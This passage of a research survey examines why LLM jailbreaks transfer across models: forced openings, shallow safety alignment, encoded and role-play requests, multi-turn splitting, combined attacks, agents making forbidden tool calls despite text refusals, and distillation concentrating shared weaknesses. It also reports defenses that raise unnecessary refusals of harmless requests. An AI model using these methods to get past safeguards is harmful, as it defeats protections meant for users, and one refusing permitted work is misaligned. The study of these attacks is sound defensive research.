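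But the required opening never worked on Claude. If both models have the conflict, it evidently doesn't have to make them vulnerable to the same prompt. Combinations worked much better, and one that used both techniques along with several others succeeded on 93% of the held-out requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. That combination also encoded the request, so competing objectives can't fully explain its success. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training or internals, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

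### Safety training that stops after the first words

Both attacks try to control how the response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a reason this is so effective. They measured the KL divergence between safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B and their respective pretrained models at every token of a harmful answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterward, which showed that safety training had mostly changed how the models begin their responses.

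The opening words of a response can strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The pretrained Llama model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the safety-trained Llama, which went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% of the time when given 40.

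The formula also holds partway through a response if the reference odds take account of the words so far. After a compliant opening, a refusal is unlikely under the reference model, but the reward should still multiply the odds of refusing. If training has barely changed the model at that point, those odds barely increase. In the invented jailbreak above, the probability of refusing would be 0.1% instead of 5%. Shallow training therefore makes the conflict worse than the ideal solution would.

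Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data cause the problem. People do not write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason for the shallowness of safety training. Once a refusal is under way, the pretrained model can already predict the rest of it, and training changes a model little where its predictions are already confident. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its output probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. In their measurements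 on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to an average of around 0.5, and ε = 0.5 is too large for the bound to be useful. The theory is probably right about the direction of the effect, but it does not show how much of the shallowness the effect causes.

Developers can make safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, using example responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The success rate of GCG's adversarial suffixes fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another, while the model's general helpfulness score dropped only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training in stages. Between tokens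 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, staged training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, and the models better resisted attacks that supplied their opening words.

Deeper safety training has limits as a remedy. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed late in a refusal can still turn the rest of the response harmful, so a model also needs to be able to recover from harmful text anywhere in its response. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence that safety training is shallow comes from selected models and settings, and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

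### Recognizing harm but answering anyway

A jailbreak might instead work because the model fails to detect that the request is harmful, in which case helpfulness and refusal don't conflict. Researchers can look for the difference between these two cases in the model's activations.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form and placed both in role-play settings. The models refused between 41% and 99% of plain harmful requests, but at most 10% on average in the role-play settings. They then measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in the models' activations, where 1 means all of it. Three models had enough cases where role-play overturned a refusal, and enough where the model still refused,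 to compare the two. When role-play overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less influence by the time they began to answer. That fits a conflict between objectives better than a failure to recognize harm. In the most successful settings, restoring the missing difference at the start of the answer brought back refusal in every case. A related experiment, which undid only the effect of the fictional scenario, was much less selective and raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points. The role-play prompts for the Llama and Qwen models also left out a standard system message that the plain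 requests had included, which may explain part of the drop in refusals.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides further evidence for this. It inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at various points in a harmful response and read the model's activations there. The activations indicated harm more clearly the further the response had gone, so a model can apparently keep writing a harmful answer even as its activations show that the answer is harmful.

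### Training models to reason about safety

If models comply with harmful requests because the first few words of a response strongly influence the rest, reasoning before answering might help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method based on that idea. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and trains it only to be helpful. It then gives the model written safety rules and collects responses whose reasoning refers to them. It trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn the rules themselves. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules.

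OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second result is more informative because a developer can always lower the attack success rate by rewarding refusal across the board, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests too. To improve on both measures, a model must get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The comparison does not separate the effect of the method from o1's greater general ability.

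Tests on smaller open models are much less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier used the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced either harmful answers or unnecessary refusals, but it did not reduce both in any model.

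Ri and colleagues also applied nine published defenses to the four models, and none of the 36 combinations lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of unnecessary refusals. One defense, STAR-1, trains models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. On Qwen3-8B, it cut ASR from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised unnecessary refusals from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same training data had the opposite effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, raising ASR from 26.5% to 71.7% and cutting unnecessary refusals from 44.9% to 14.8%. Ri and colleagues did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

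Training in reasoning can weaken refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning problems could use reasoning to bypass their safety training, and that a small amount of STAR-1 data restored their safety. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions before safety training. The models then more often made their safety judgments before any harmful planning, and jailbreaks were mostly less effective, but the models also refused more harmless requests.

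Another result is consistent with a pull from the reference model but does not establish it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) taught smaller models to reason about safety from the outputs of larger ones. When they compared token probabilities, unsafe responses showed a lower KL divergence from the model as it was before this training. They then drew eight responses to each prompt and kept the one whose activations least resembled the earlier model's, which reduced ASR by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. But the training was meant to replace unsafe answers with safe ones, so wherever it failed, we would expect an unsafe answer close to the old model's, whether the old behavior had overridden the new training or the training had never covered that kind of prompt.

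OpenAI has since tried to avoid making the model choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training that instead rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe. The paper reports that this method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, improved both safety and helpfulness.

The formula suggests why this might work. Suppose the invented jailbreak example also had a third possible response, a safe partial answer with the same reward as refusing. Before rewards are counted, the jailbreak makes a flat refusal 1,000 times less likely than compliance, but it might make the partial answer only 10 times less likely, because that answer still follows most of the instructions. The model would then respond safely about 85% of the time instead of 5%, even though the objectives would still conflict.

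### Shared strategies, different prompts

Competing objectives can explain why a strategy works on several companies' models while a particular prompt does not. The odds of refusal depend on the reference model, the reward and β, which all differ between developers. Because the odds depend exponentially on the reward, modest differences in reward can have a large effect. In the last row of the first table, doubling the reward advantage raises the probability of refusing the same jailbreak from 5% to 75%. A prompt could therefore succeed often on GPT-4 and never on Claude even if both models had the same kind of conflict.

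This flexibility is also a weakness, because one can attribute a prompt's success to helpfulness outweighing refusal and its failure to a large enough reward for refusal. Outsiders cannot check either claim on a commercial model because they do not know its reward or its reference model. For example, GPT-5.1 is much more vulnerable than GPT-OSS 120B to attacks that use code or formal structure. The guess that training to handle structured requests made GPT-5.1 more vulnerable is a reasonable explanation by competing objectives, but nobody could have used it to predict the size of the gap.

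The competing-objectives explanation fits broad attack patterns better than mutated templates. Persuasion and nesting a request in a harmless-looking task both give the model a seemingly legitimate reason to help, and both transfer between different companies' models. Mutated templates also rely on instructions that discourage refusal, yet they transferred badly. If patching is the reason, transfer depends on what each company's safety training happened to cover, as well as on the conflict between helpfulness and refusal.

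Open models would allow a stricter test. Researchers could train several copies of one pretrained model with different values of β or different rewards for refusal, then try the same jailbreaks on each. They could also measure how much each jailbreak lowers the odds of refusal under the reference model. If the explanation is right, those measurements should predict which jailbreaks work on which copy.

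## Mismatched generalization: abilities that safety training does not cover

Competing objectives can explain a jailbreak only if safety training favors refusing that prompt, and on some prompts safety training may have hardly any effect. Wei and colleagues call this second explanation mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, so a model learns to read ciphers, program code and data formats that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training is narrower, with far fewer examples, most of them presumably ordinary requests in ordinary prose.

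Suppose pretraining has given a model the ability to read encoded text. Its training to follow instructions carries over, so it can also obey instructions written in that code. Its training to refuse carries over less well, and the model answers a harmful encoded request as competently as a harmless one. The ASR then depends on two quantities:

ASR = a × (1 − r)

Two independently trained models share a weakness when both understand most harmful requests in some format well enough to answer or refuse them, but refuse few of the ones they understand. A model that cannot read the format is safe only because it cannot understand the requests. Models could easily share a weakness by accident, because pretraining on much the same web text gives them similar abilities, and no developer can write safety examples for every format.

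### Encoded requests in 2023

The 2023 study that proposed this explanation also tested it, using the same 32 requests as for competing objectives. One attack encoded both the request and the answer in Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Another used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The hand labels included "unclear" for responses that were off topic or showed no understanding of the prompt, which helps distinguish a model that couldn't follow the request from one that refused it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

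| Encoding and model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, GPT-4 | 11 (34%) | 21 | 0 |
| Base64, Claude v1.3 | 12 (38%) | 18 | 2 |
| Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 (3%) | 2 | 29 |
| ROT13, GPT-4 | 5 (16%) | 7 | 20 |
| ROT13, Claude v1.3 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 29 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the Base64 attack because it mostly could not read the encoding, and it failed on a harmless encoded request too. A popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, so the older model was not more robust in general. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 therefore seems to have created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. The Base64 attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on GPT-4 and on Claude, which came from a different company, as we would expect if both models had learned the encoding and neither developer's safety training had covered it.

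GPT-4 still refused two thirds of the encoded requests, and Claude refused more than half. If neither developer had trained on such inputs, refusal carried over to them fairly well, but not completely.

Encoding the answer also mattered. When only the request was encoded, the attack worked on three of 32 requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues compare an encoded answer to a forced agreeable opening, because in both cases the text already written influences whether the model goes on to refuse. The best-known example of mismatched generalization may therefore work partly because of competing objectives.

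They also suggested that later models might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, and that such new abilities could give attackers more to exploit. In Xu and colleagues' survey, cipher attacks worked fairly often on several capable models but almost never on o1-mini, so a new ability evidently doesn't have to create a lasting weakness.

### Closing a gap with data

The role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3. On the larger set of 317 requests, the rates were 86% and 0%. The prompt looked almost universal on OpenAI's models but did not transfer to Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. If so, Anthropic had used targeted data to close a gap that OpenAI had left open.

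Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play frames, so it had probably learned to refuse the frames themselves as well as harmful requests. The training did not protect it against other attacks, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

More recent experiments differ on how well training on such data generalizes. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) trained OLMoE, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Training against a single type of attack gave limited protection against others. Training against a mixture of attacks raised the model's safety scores from 0.20–0.25 to 0.87–0.99 on new harmful requests disguised in three ways. The method adjusted selected subnetworks, so ordinary safety training might not do as well.

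*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less success with safety training against prompts that break off mid-text, which a model tends to complete. Training on three kinds of unfinished prompt made most of the other kinds more effective as attacks. The paper suggests that the model had learned surface patterns, and also that an abrupt refusal conflicts with its pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently. The second explanation is another case of competing objectives, and it implies that adding training examples may not be enough to close a gap.

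### Changes of task and format

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on less extreme changes than encoding, using 1,442 harmful requests. It presented each request directly, inside six known jailbreaks, and as two judgment tasks. In one task, the model chose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and in the other it labeled an answer safe or unsafe.

GPT-4 Turbo gave no harmful answers to the direct requests, but failed on 6.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 15.1% of the safety judgments. Meta's Llama 3 8B failed on 2.1% of the direct requests and 66.1% of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would fail on half. These results are weak evidence for mismatched generalization, which requires a model to do the task competently while failing to refuse. A small model that picks the wrong option may just be bad at the task. Some failures were also refusals to take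 the multiple-choice test, which accounted for 13.9 percentage points of Llama 2 13B's 31.6% failure rate.

In a more useful comparison from the same study, Mou and colleagues placed three ordinary questions with answers before the jailbreak prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose on all ten open models, which came from five developers, though by less than three percentage points on four of the models. On Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, it rose from 18.6% to 36.1%. It did not rise on any of the three commercial models. The added examples were harmless, so this looks like a gap in the formats covered by safety training, which the open models shared and the commercial models did not. A run of helpful answers could also make another helpful answer more likely, in which case the cause would be a conflict between helpfulness and refusal.

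Models' resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely by type of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) found an average difference of 47 percentage points between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories, compared with 16.8 points in its ordinary safety tests. The paper likens safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the general rule. However, some attacks are stronger than others on nearly every model, which alone would produce a wide spread.

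### Long conversations and combined attacks

Safety training examples often consist of one request and one response. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, suspected that refusal would carry over poorly to conversations where a user approaches a harmful goal gradually. They split each of 520 harmful requests into two or more milder questions and asked them in successive turns. As a control, they sent the same questions in a single message. The ranges in the table cover splitting by hand and by GPT-4.

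| Model | Several turns, judged by GPT-4 | One message, judged by GPT-4 | Several turns, judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48–56% | 18% | 14–15% |
| GPT-4 | 38–39% | 10% | 4–9% |
| Gemini Pro | 81–83% | 22% | 18–20% |
| Claude 1 | 49–74% | 13% | 12–13% |
| Claude 2 | 23–62% | 6% | 9–14% |

The best part of the design is the control, which used much the same questions but did not ask them one at a time. All five models, from three companies, gave far more harmful output when the questions came one at a time. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, flagged far fewer of the conversations than GPT-4 did. A longer conversation also gives a judge more text to flag.

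It is also unclear whether missing training data caused the effect. When each question is nearly harmless on its own, a model may fail to detect the questions' combined purpose, however many conversations its safety training included. Steering over several turns still worked fairly often on even the most robust models in the survey by Xu and colleagues. This could be because developers have not closed a gap in the training data, or because the problem is hard to solve with more examples.

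Attackers can also combine techniques, and no training set can cover every combination. In April 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested three familiar prompting techniques on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and reported that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the rates match one and five categories out of seven, so a single category changes the result by 14 points. One pair of techniques also did as well as all three. The paper attributes the effect to overload, in which several demands at once leave the model less capacity to judge safety, but its comparison does not distinguish overload from a lack of similar training examples.

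Combining techniques may work no better than trying each one separately. In the 2023 study, Base64 and two techniques based on competing objectives, each used alone, succeeded on 34%, 22% and 25% of requests with GPT-4. If those successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on 1 − 0.66 × 0.78 × 0.75 = 61% of requests. A single prompt that combined them worked on 56%, which is no better than trying them one after another. On Claude v1.3, the same calculation gives 48%, but the combined prompt worked on 66%. The Claude result is better evidence that a combination can defeat safety training that handles its parts, though the difference is only about six requests.

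### From refusing in text to acting with tools

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which issue tool calls (structured commands that other software carries out). A model trained mainly to refuse harmful requests in words might still act on them through tool calls.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested models from six companies in 17,420 simulated runs. The models had mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and the researchers recorded whether they attempted a forbidden call, such as retrieving the records of patients in a drug trial. With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the jailbreak runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Most of that difference came from how often the models used tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call,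 each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Some models refused in text but still made the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 text refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. But Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, which the model wrote after all tool calls had ended. In some runs the model may have refused only after seeing what the tool returned, which would be a late refusal rather than a separate failure in how it acts.

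In October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. They tested open models from five developers on 384 harmful groups each and used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call in the tool version without added pressure. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the same rate for requests the model had not refused in chat.

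| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would be zero if refusal carried over perfectly, and about equal to the fourth if it did not carry over at all. All five models fall in between. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat, while for Qwen the chat refusal made little difference. Command R looks safest because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

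These results fit mismatched generalization fairly well. The models could use the tools, and safety training had reduced harmful text more than harmful calls. Adding pressure made much less difference than moving from chat to tools, so a deliberate attack was not the main cause. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% on Gemma and from 63% to 39% on Qwen. The models could evidently apply some of what they had learned when reminded, so they did not completely lack relevant training.

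The design's one important weakness, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tool versions also used different wording and named specific tools, so the wording may account for part of the effect. The fixed rules were a smaller problem, since they flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

### Measuring distance from the safety data

If the only evidence that a jailbreak lies outside the safety data is that it worked, the explanation is circular and cannot be tested. Researchers often attribute attacks to mismatched generalization or competing objectives by type alone. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, lists encoded requests under the first and forced openings under the second. Zhou and colleagues attribute an attack based on nested fiction to mismatched generalization, although Chowdhury and colleagues'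 role-play experiments fit competing objectives better.

Mismatched generalization has difficulty explaining persuasion, which uses ordinary prose in a format that is not obviously unfamiliar, yet transfers better than most attacks. The explanation could still hold if the developers' safety data lacked persuasive pretexts, but outsiders can't check this because companies keep most of that data secret. Even the role-play result depends on an inference about how Anthropic trained Claude.

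Researchers can avoid this problem by training models themselves. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on one of two public safety datasets. Each dataset had 110,800 examples, including 52,123 refusals of harmful requests. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, measured how often the model did not refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was about 0.97 or higher when two models shared both the pretrained model and the safety data. It fell to 0.56 when the safety data differed.

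So the choice of safety data strongly affects which jailbreaks work, as the explanation requires. This is better evidence than any comparison of commercial models, because the pretrained model and the rest of the training stayed the same. However, the two safety datasets differed in more than coverage, since one included 10,087 refusals of harmless requests and the other had none. Showing that coverage was responsible would also require evidence that each model refused best on the prompts nearest to its own safety data.

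Any distance measure used for that purpose has to account for how each model represents the prompt. Chang and colleagues also compared models with the same pretraining data and the same safety data but separate pretraining runs, and these correlated at only 0.81. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the models shared a pretraining run. A measure based only on the words would place a prompt equally far from the safety data in both models, so it could not explain this difference.

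*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) offers a partial precedent. It altered 159 harmful requests with random capitalization and translation, then compared distances between internal representations for the altered and original versions. It used the worst case for each request to compute a score for how well a defense carries over to the altered versions. Its own defense scored up to 0.8 on Llama 3 8B, and two earlier ones scored 0.6 and 0.7. Testing the explanation requires a measure that does not depend on whether an attack succeeds. This score meets that requirement, but it measures how well a defense carries over, not how far a prompt is from the training data.

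For a full test, researchers would use an open model with published safety data and record their predictions before running any attacks. They would measure the model's ability in each format on harmless requests, then use its activations from before safety training to measure how far harmful requests in that format lie from the nearest safety examples. Formats with high ability and large distance should have the highest attack success rates. Adding safety examples in one format should raise refusals of harmful requests in that format and nearby ones, without making the model refuse harmless requests. The same attack should work on a second model only if ability and distance are both high there too. If persuasion succeeded on prompts close to the safety data, mismatched generalization would be the wrong explanation for it.

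## Shared training data and distillation from common teachers

When Chang and colleagues trained copies of one pretrained model on different safety data, the copies became vulnerable to different jailbreaks. If similar data also leads to similar vulnerabilities, models from companies with overlapping training data could fail on the same prompts. The overlap could come from pretraining on the same web text, similar preference data (the answers and ratings used to teach a model which responses people want), or distillation from the same stronger models.

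Ghanem predicts how each kind of overlap should make models alike, but did not test these predictions. Models trained on the same web text should treat similar things as normal and be equally exposed to bad data planted online. Models that share alignment data should have similar habits of refusal. Models that share a teacher should make nearly identical errors, and attacks that work on one should also work on the others.

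### Overlapping web text

AI companies train on large parts of the same public web, but outsiders mostly cannot see what each company collected, so they cannot measure the overlap. Ghanem suggests planting marked text in public sources and checking which models pick it up.

Insecure code is the best example of a weakness that models probably learned from common text. Ghanem cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. The models differed only slightly and made broadly the same mistakes. Such mistakes are common in public code, so all nine models probably learned them from it.

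For jailbreaks, the link to web text is an inference. Similar pretraining text would give models similar abilities, such as reading Base64, which the mismatched generalization explanation depends on. It would also give them similar expectations about how a text continues after an agreeable opening, which the competing objectives explanation depends on. Overlapping web text is therefore a reason to expect both explanations to apply to models from several companies at once.

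Errors on ordinary questions give some idea of how similar different companies' models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The comparison with random guessing makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance.

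Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on the first leaderboard and about 7 on the second, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although according to the paper there was no known public connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests an undisclosed common origin.

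Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping web text, similar preference training and similar architectures as possible causes, but did not test any of them.

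The trend in wrong answers is only weak evidence of a similar trend in failed refusals. If the trend did carry over, we might expect the most capable models to share the most jailbreaks. FAR.AI's 2026 test doesn't support this. It found universal jailbreaks only on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though filters around GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 may explain why it found none on those models.

### Similar preference data

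Much less is known about overlap in preference data. Anyone can train on public datasets of refusals and ratings, but companies rarely disclose how much they do. It is plausible, but undocumented, that companies also give their human raters similar guidelines. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, as Goel and colleagues point out, so labeling the data with a language model is an attractive alternative. If two companies use the same model for this, both are in effect distilling its judgments.

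Similar preference data could leave the same topics uncovered in several models, or teach them to make the same exceptions. If raters everywhere preferred a helpful answer when the user gave a respectable reason for asking, models trained on those ratings would all be somewhat vulnerable to persuasion. Persuasion transfers well between models and is hard to explain as mismatched generalization. Nobody seems to have tested whether shared preference data contributes to this vulnerability.

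Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence that something in post-training makes models more alike. They compared Falcon3 7B with two models of similar size and accuracy from other developers, before and after instruction tuning. On their similarity score, 0 means the models agree no more than they would if their answers were independent, and 1 is the maximum.

| Compared with Falcon3 7B | Pretrained versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
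|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They think the likely cause is that developers tune on similar instruction data. But the score uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, and it rises when models become more confident. Two identical models would score 0 if they spread their probability evenly over the options, and higher if they became equally confident in the same answers. Instruction tuning may have made these models more confident as well as more alike, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

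In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled experiment. They took survey questions where the majority answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100%. They then trained pretrained models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on each set, using several sequences of training methods.

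All three models moved toward the group that was better represented in the data. They exaggerated the imbalance on questions the training had covered, and shifted less, but in the same direction, on other questions. The sequence of training methods affected the exaggeration more than the choice of model did. So the same data can push models with different pretraining toward the same preferences.

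Early preferences could also be hard to remove. When Liu and colleagues applied preference optimization with balanced data to a model that already favored one group, the model's preference changed little. Reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing examples. If refusal behaves the same way, models from two companies that started with the same public data might keep some of that data's gaps through later private training.

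That "if" matters because the experiment measured opinions, not jailbreaks. No published experiment appears to vary preference data alone and then measure whether attacks transfer. Chang and colleagues did measure jailbreaks, but they varied whole safety datasets, which differed in more than their preferences, and the models they compared had learned from the same pretraining text. A more direct test would compare models with different pretraining, some given the same preference data and some given different data. It is reasonable to hypothesize that shared preference data helps attacks transfer, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

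### Distillation from the same models

Distillation is better documented, at least among open models. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* lists models from five developers that community members have further trained on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. There is less evidence for commercial models, and it is more disputed. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) mentions OpenAI's allegation that ChatGPT served as a teacher for DeepSeek.

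A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. *Residual-as-Teacher* points out that some of the teacher's prediction error can persist in the student even with abundant data. More examples from the same teacher contain more of the same errors. Students that share a teacher could therefore acquire the same weaknesses, whatever their original developers did.

The October 2026 paper on vulnerability monoculture tries to measure how many different attacks someone would need to compromise most of a group of models. It argues that neither each model's attack success rate (ASR) nor the transfer rate of a single attack gives this number.

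The paper's measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is the fewest distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models:

SAR = fewest attacks needed ÷ models in the pool

A low value means that a few attacks are enough to reach the chosen share. If no set of attacks reaches it, the paper sets SAR to 1. In the invented example below, an attacker tries six attacks on each of two pools of six models. Exactly one of the six attacks succeeds against each model, so every model has the same ASR, one in six.

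| Pool (invented) | Which attacks work | SAR, all six models | SAR, half the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated weaknesses | One attack works on four models, another on the other two | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| Dispersed weaknesses | Each attack works on a different model | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |

The paper estimates the minimum number of attacks because finding it exactly is too hard for real models. The estimate comes from searching for one input that compromises as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. Any error makes the estimate too high, because a better search might have needed fewer attacks. The paper proves that if each search found the best possible input, the estimate would be at most 1 + ln τ times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to compromise. For eight models, that factor is about 3.1.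 Real searches fall short of the best possible input by an unknown amount, so the bound is looser in practice.

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests and adversarial suffixes optimized against the whole pool at once. The researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into every model in the pool and measured the pool again, then repeated this with outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed. The figures for half the pool are calculated from the paper's SAR values.

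| Pool and share to compromise | Original models | After R1 outputs | After Claude outputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Every figure fell at each step. The figures for the eight models, which came from five developers, fell most after the R1 outputs, while those for the six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama, hardly fell until the Claude outputs. After the Claude outputs, compromising half of these six models took about one suffix on average.

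In a third pool, of ten small models, the paper also tracked individual robustness, the share of attacks that fail on a single model. During distillation on R1 outputs, SAR at 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. SAR also showed a significant drop earlier in training. The paper takes these results to mean that distillation concentrates weaknesses faster than it weakens each model.

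### Other reasons for the fall

A larger percentage fall in SAR does not by itself show that the models came to share more weaknesses. If each attack fails on each model independently with probability r, a fraction r^k of the models is still uncompromised on average after k attacks. Reaching 15% therefore takes about ln 0.15 ÷ ln r attacks. With r = 0.8, that is 8.5 attacks. If r falls by 5.3%, to 0.758, the number of attacks falls by 20%, to 6.8, although the models are still independent. With r = 0.5, the same percentage fall in r reduces the number of attacks by 7%. Independent models could therefore produce a gap like the one in the experiment, or a larger one, depending on their initial robustness.

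Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, regardless of what the new data contain. If a model answered the plain request, the researchers counted it as compromised without any attack, so weaker refusals would lower SAR. Suppose three of the six models in the invented pool with dispersed weaknesses start answering the plain request. Compromising the other three takes only three attacks, so SAR drops from 1 to 0.5 even though no two models share a weakness.

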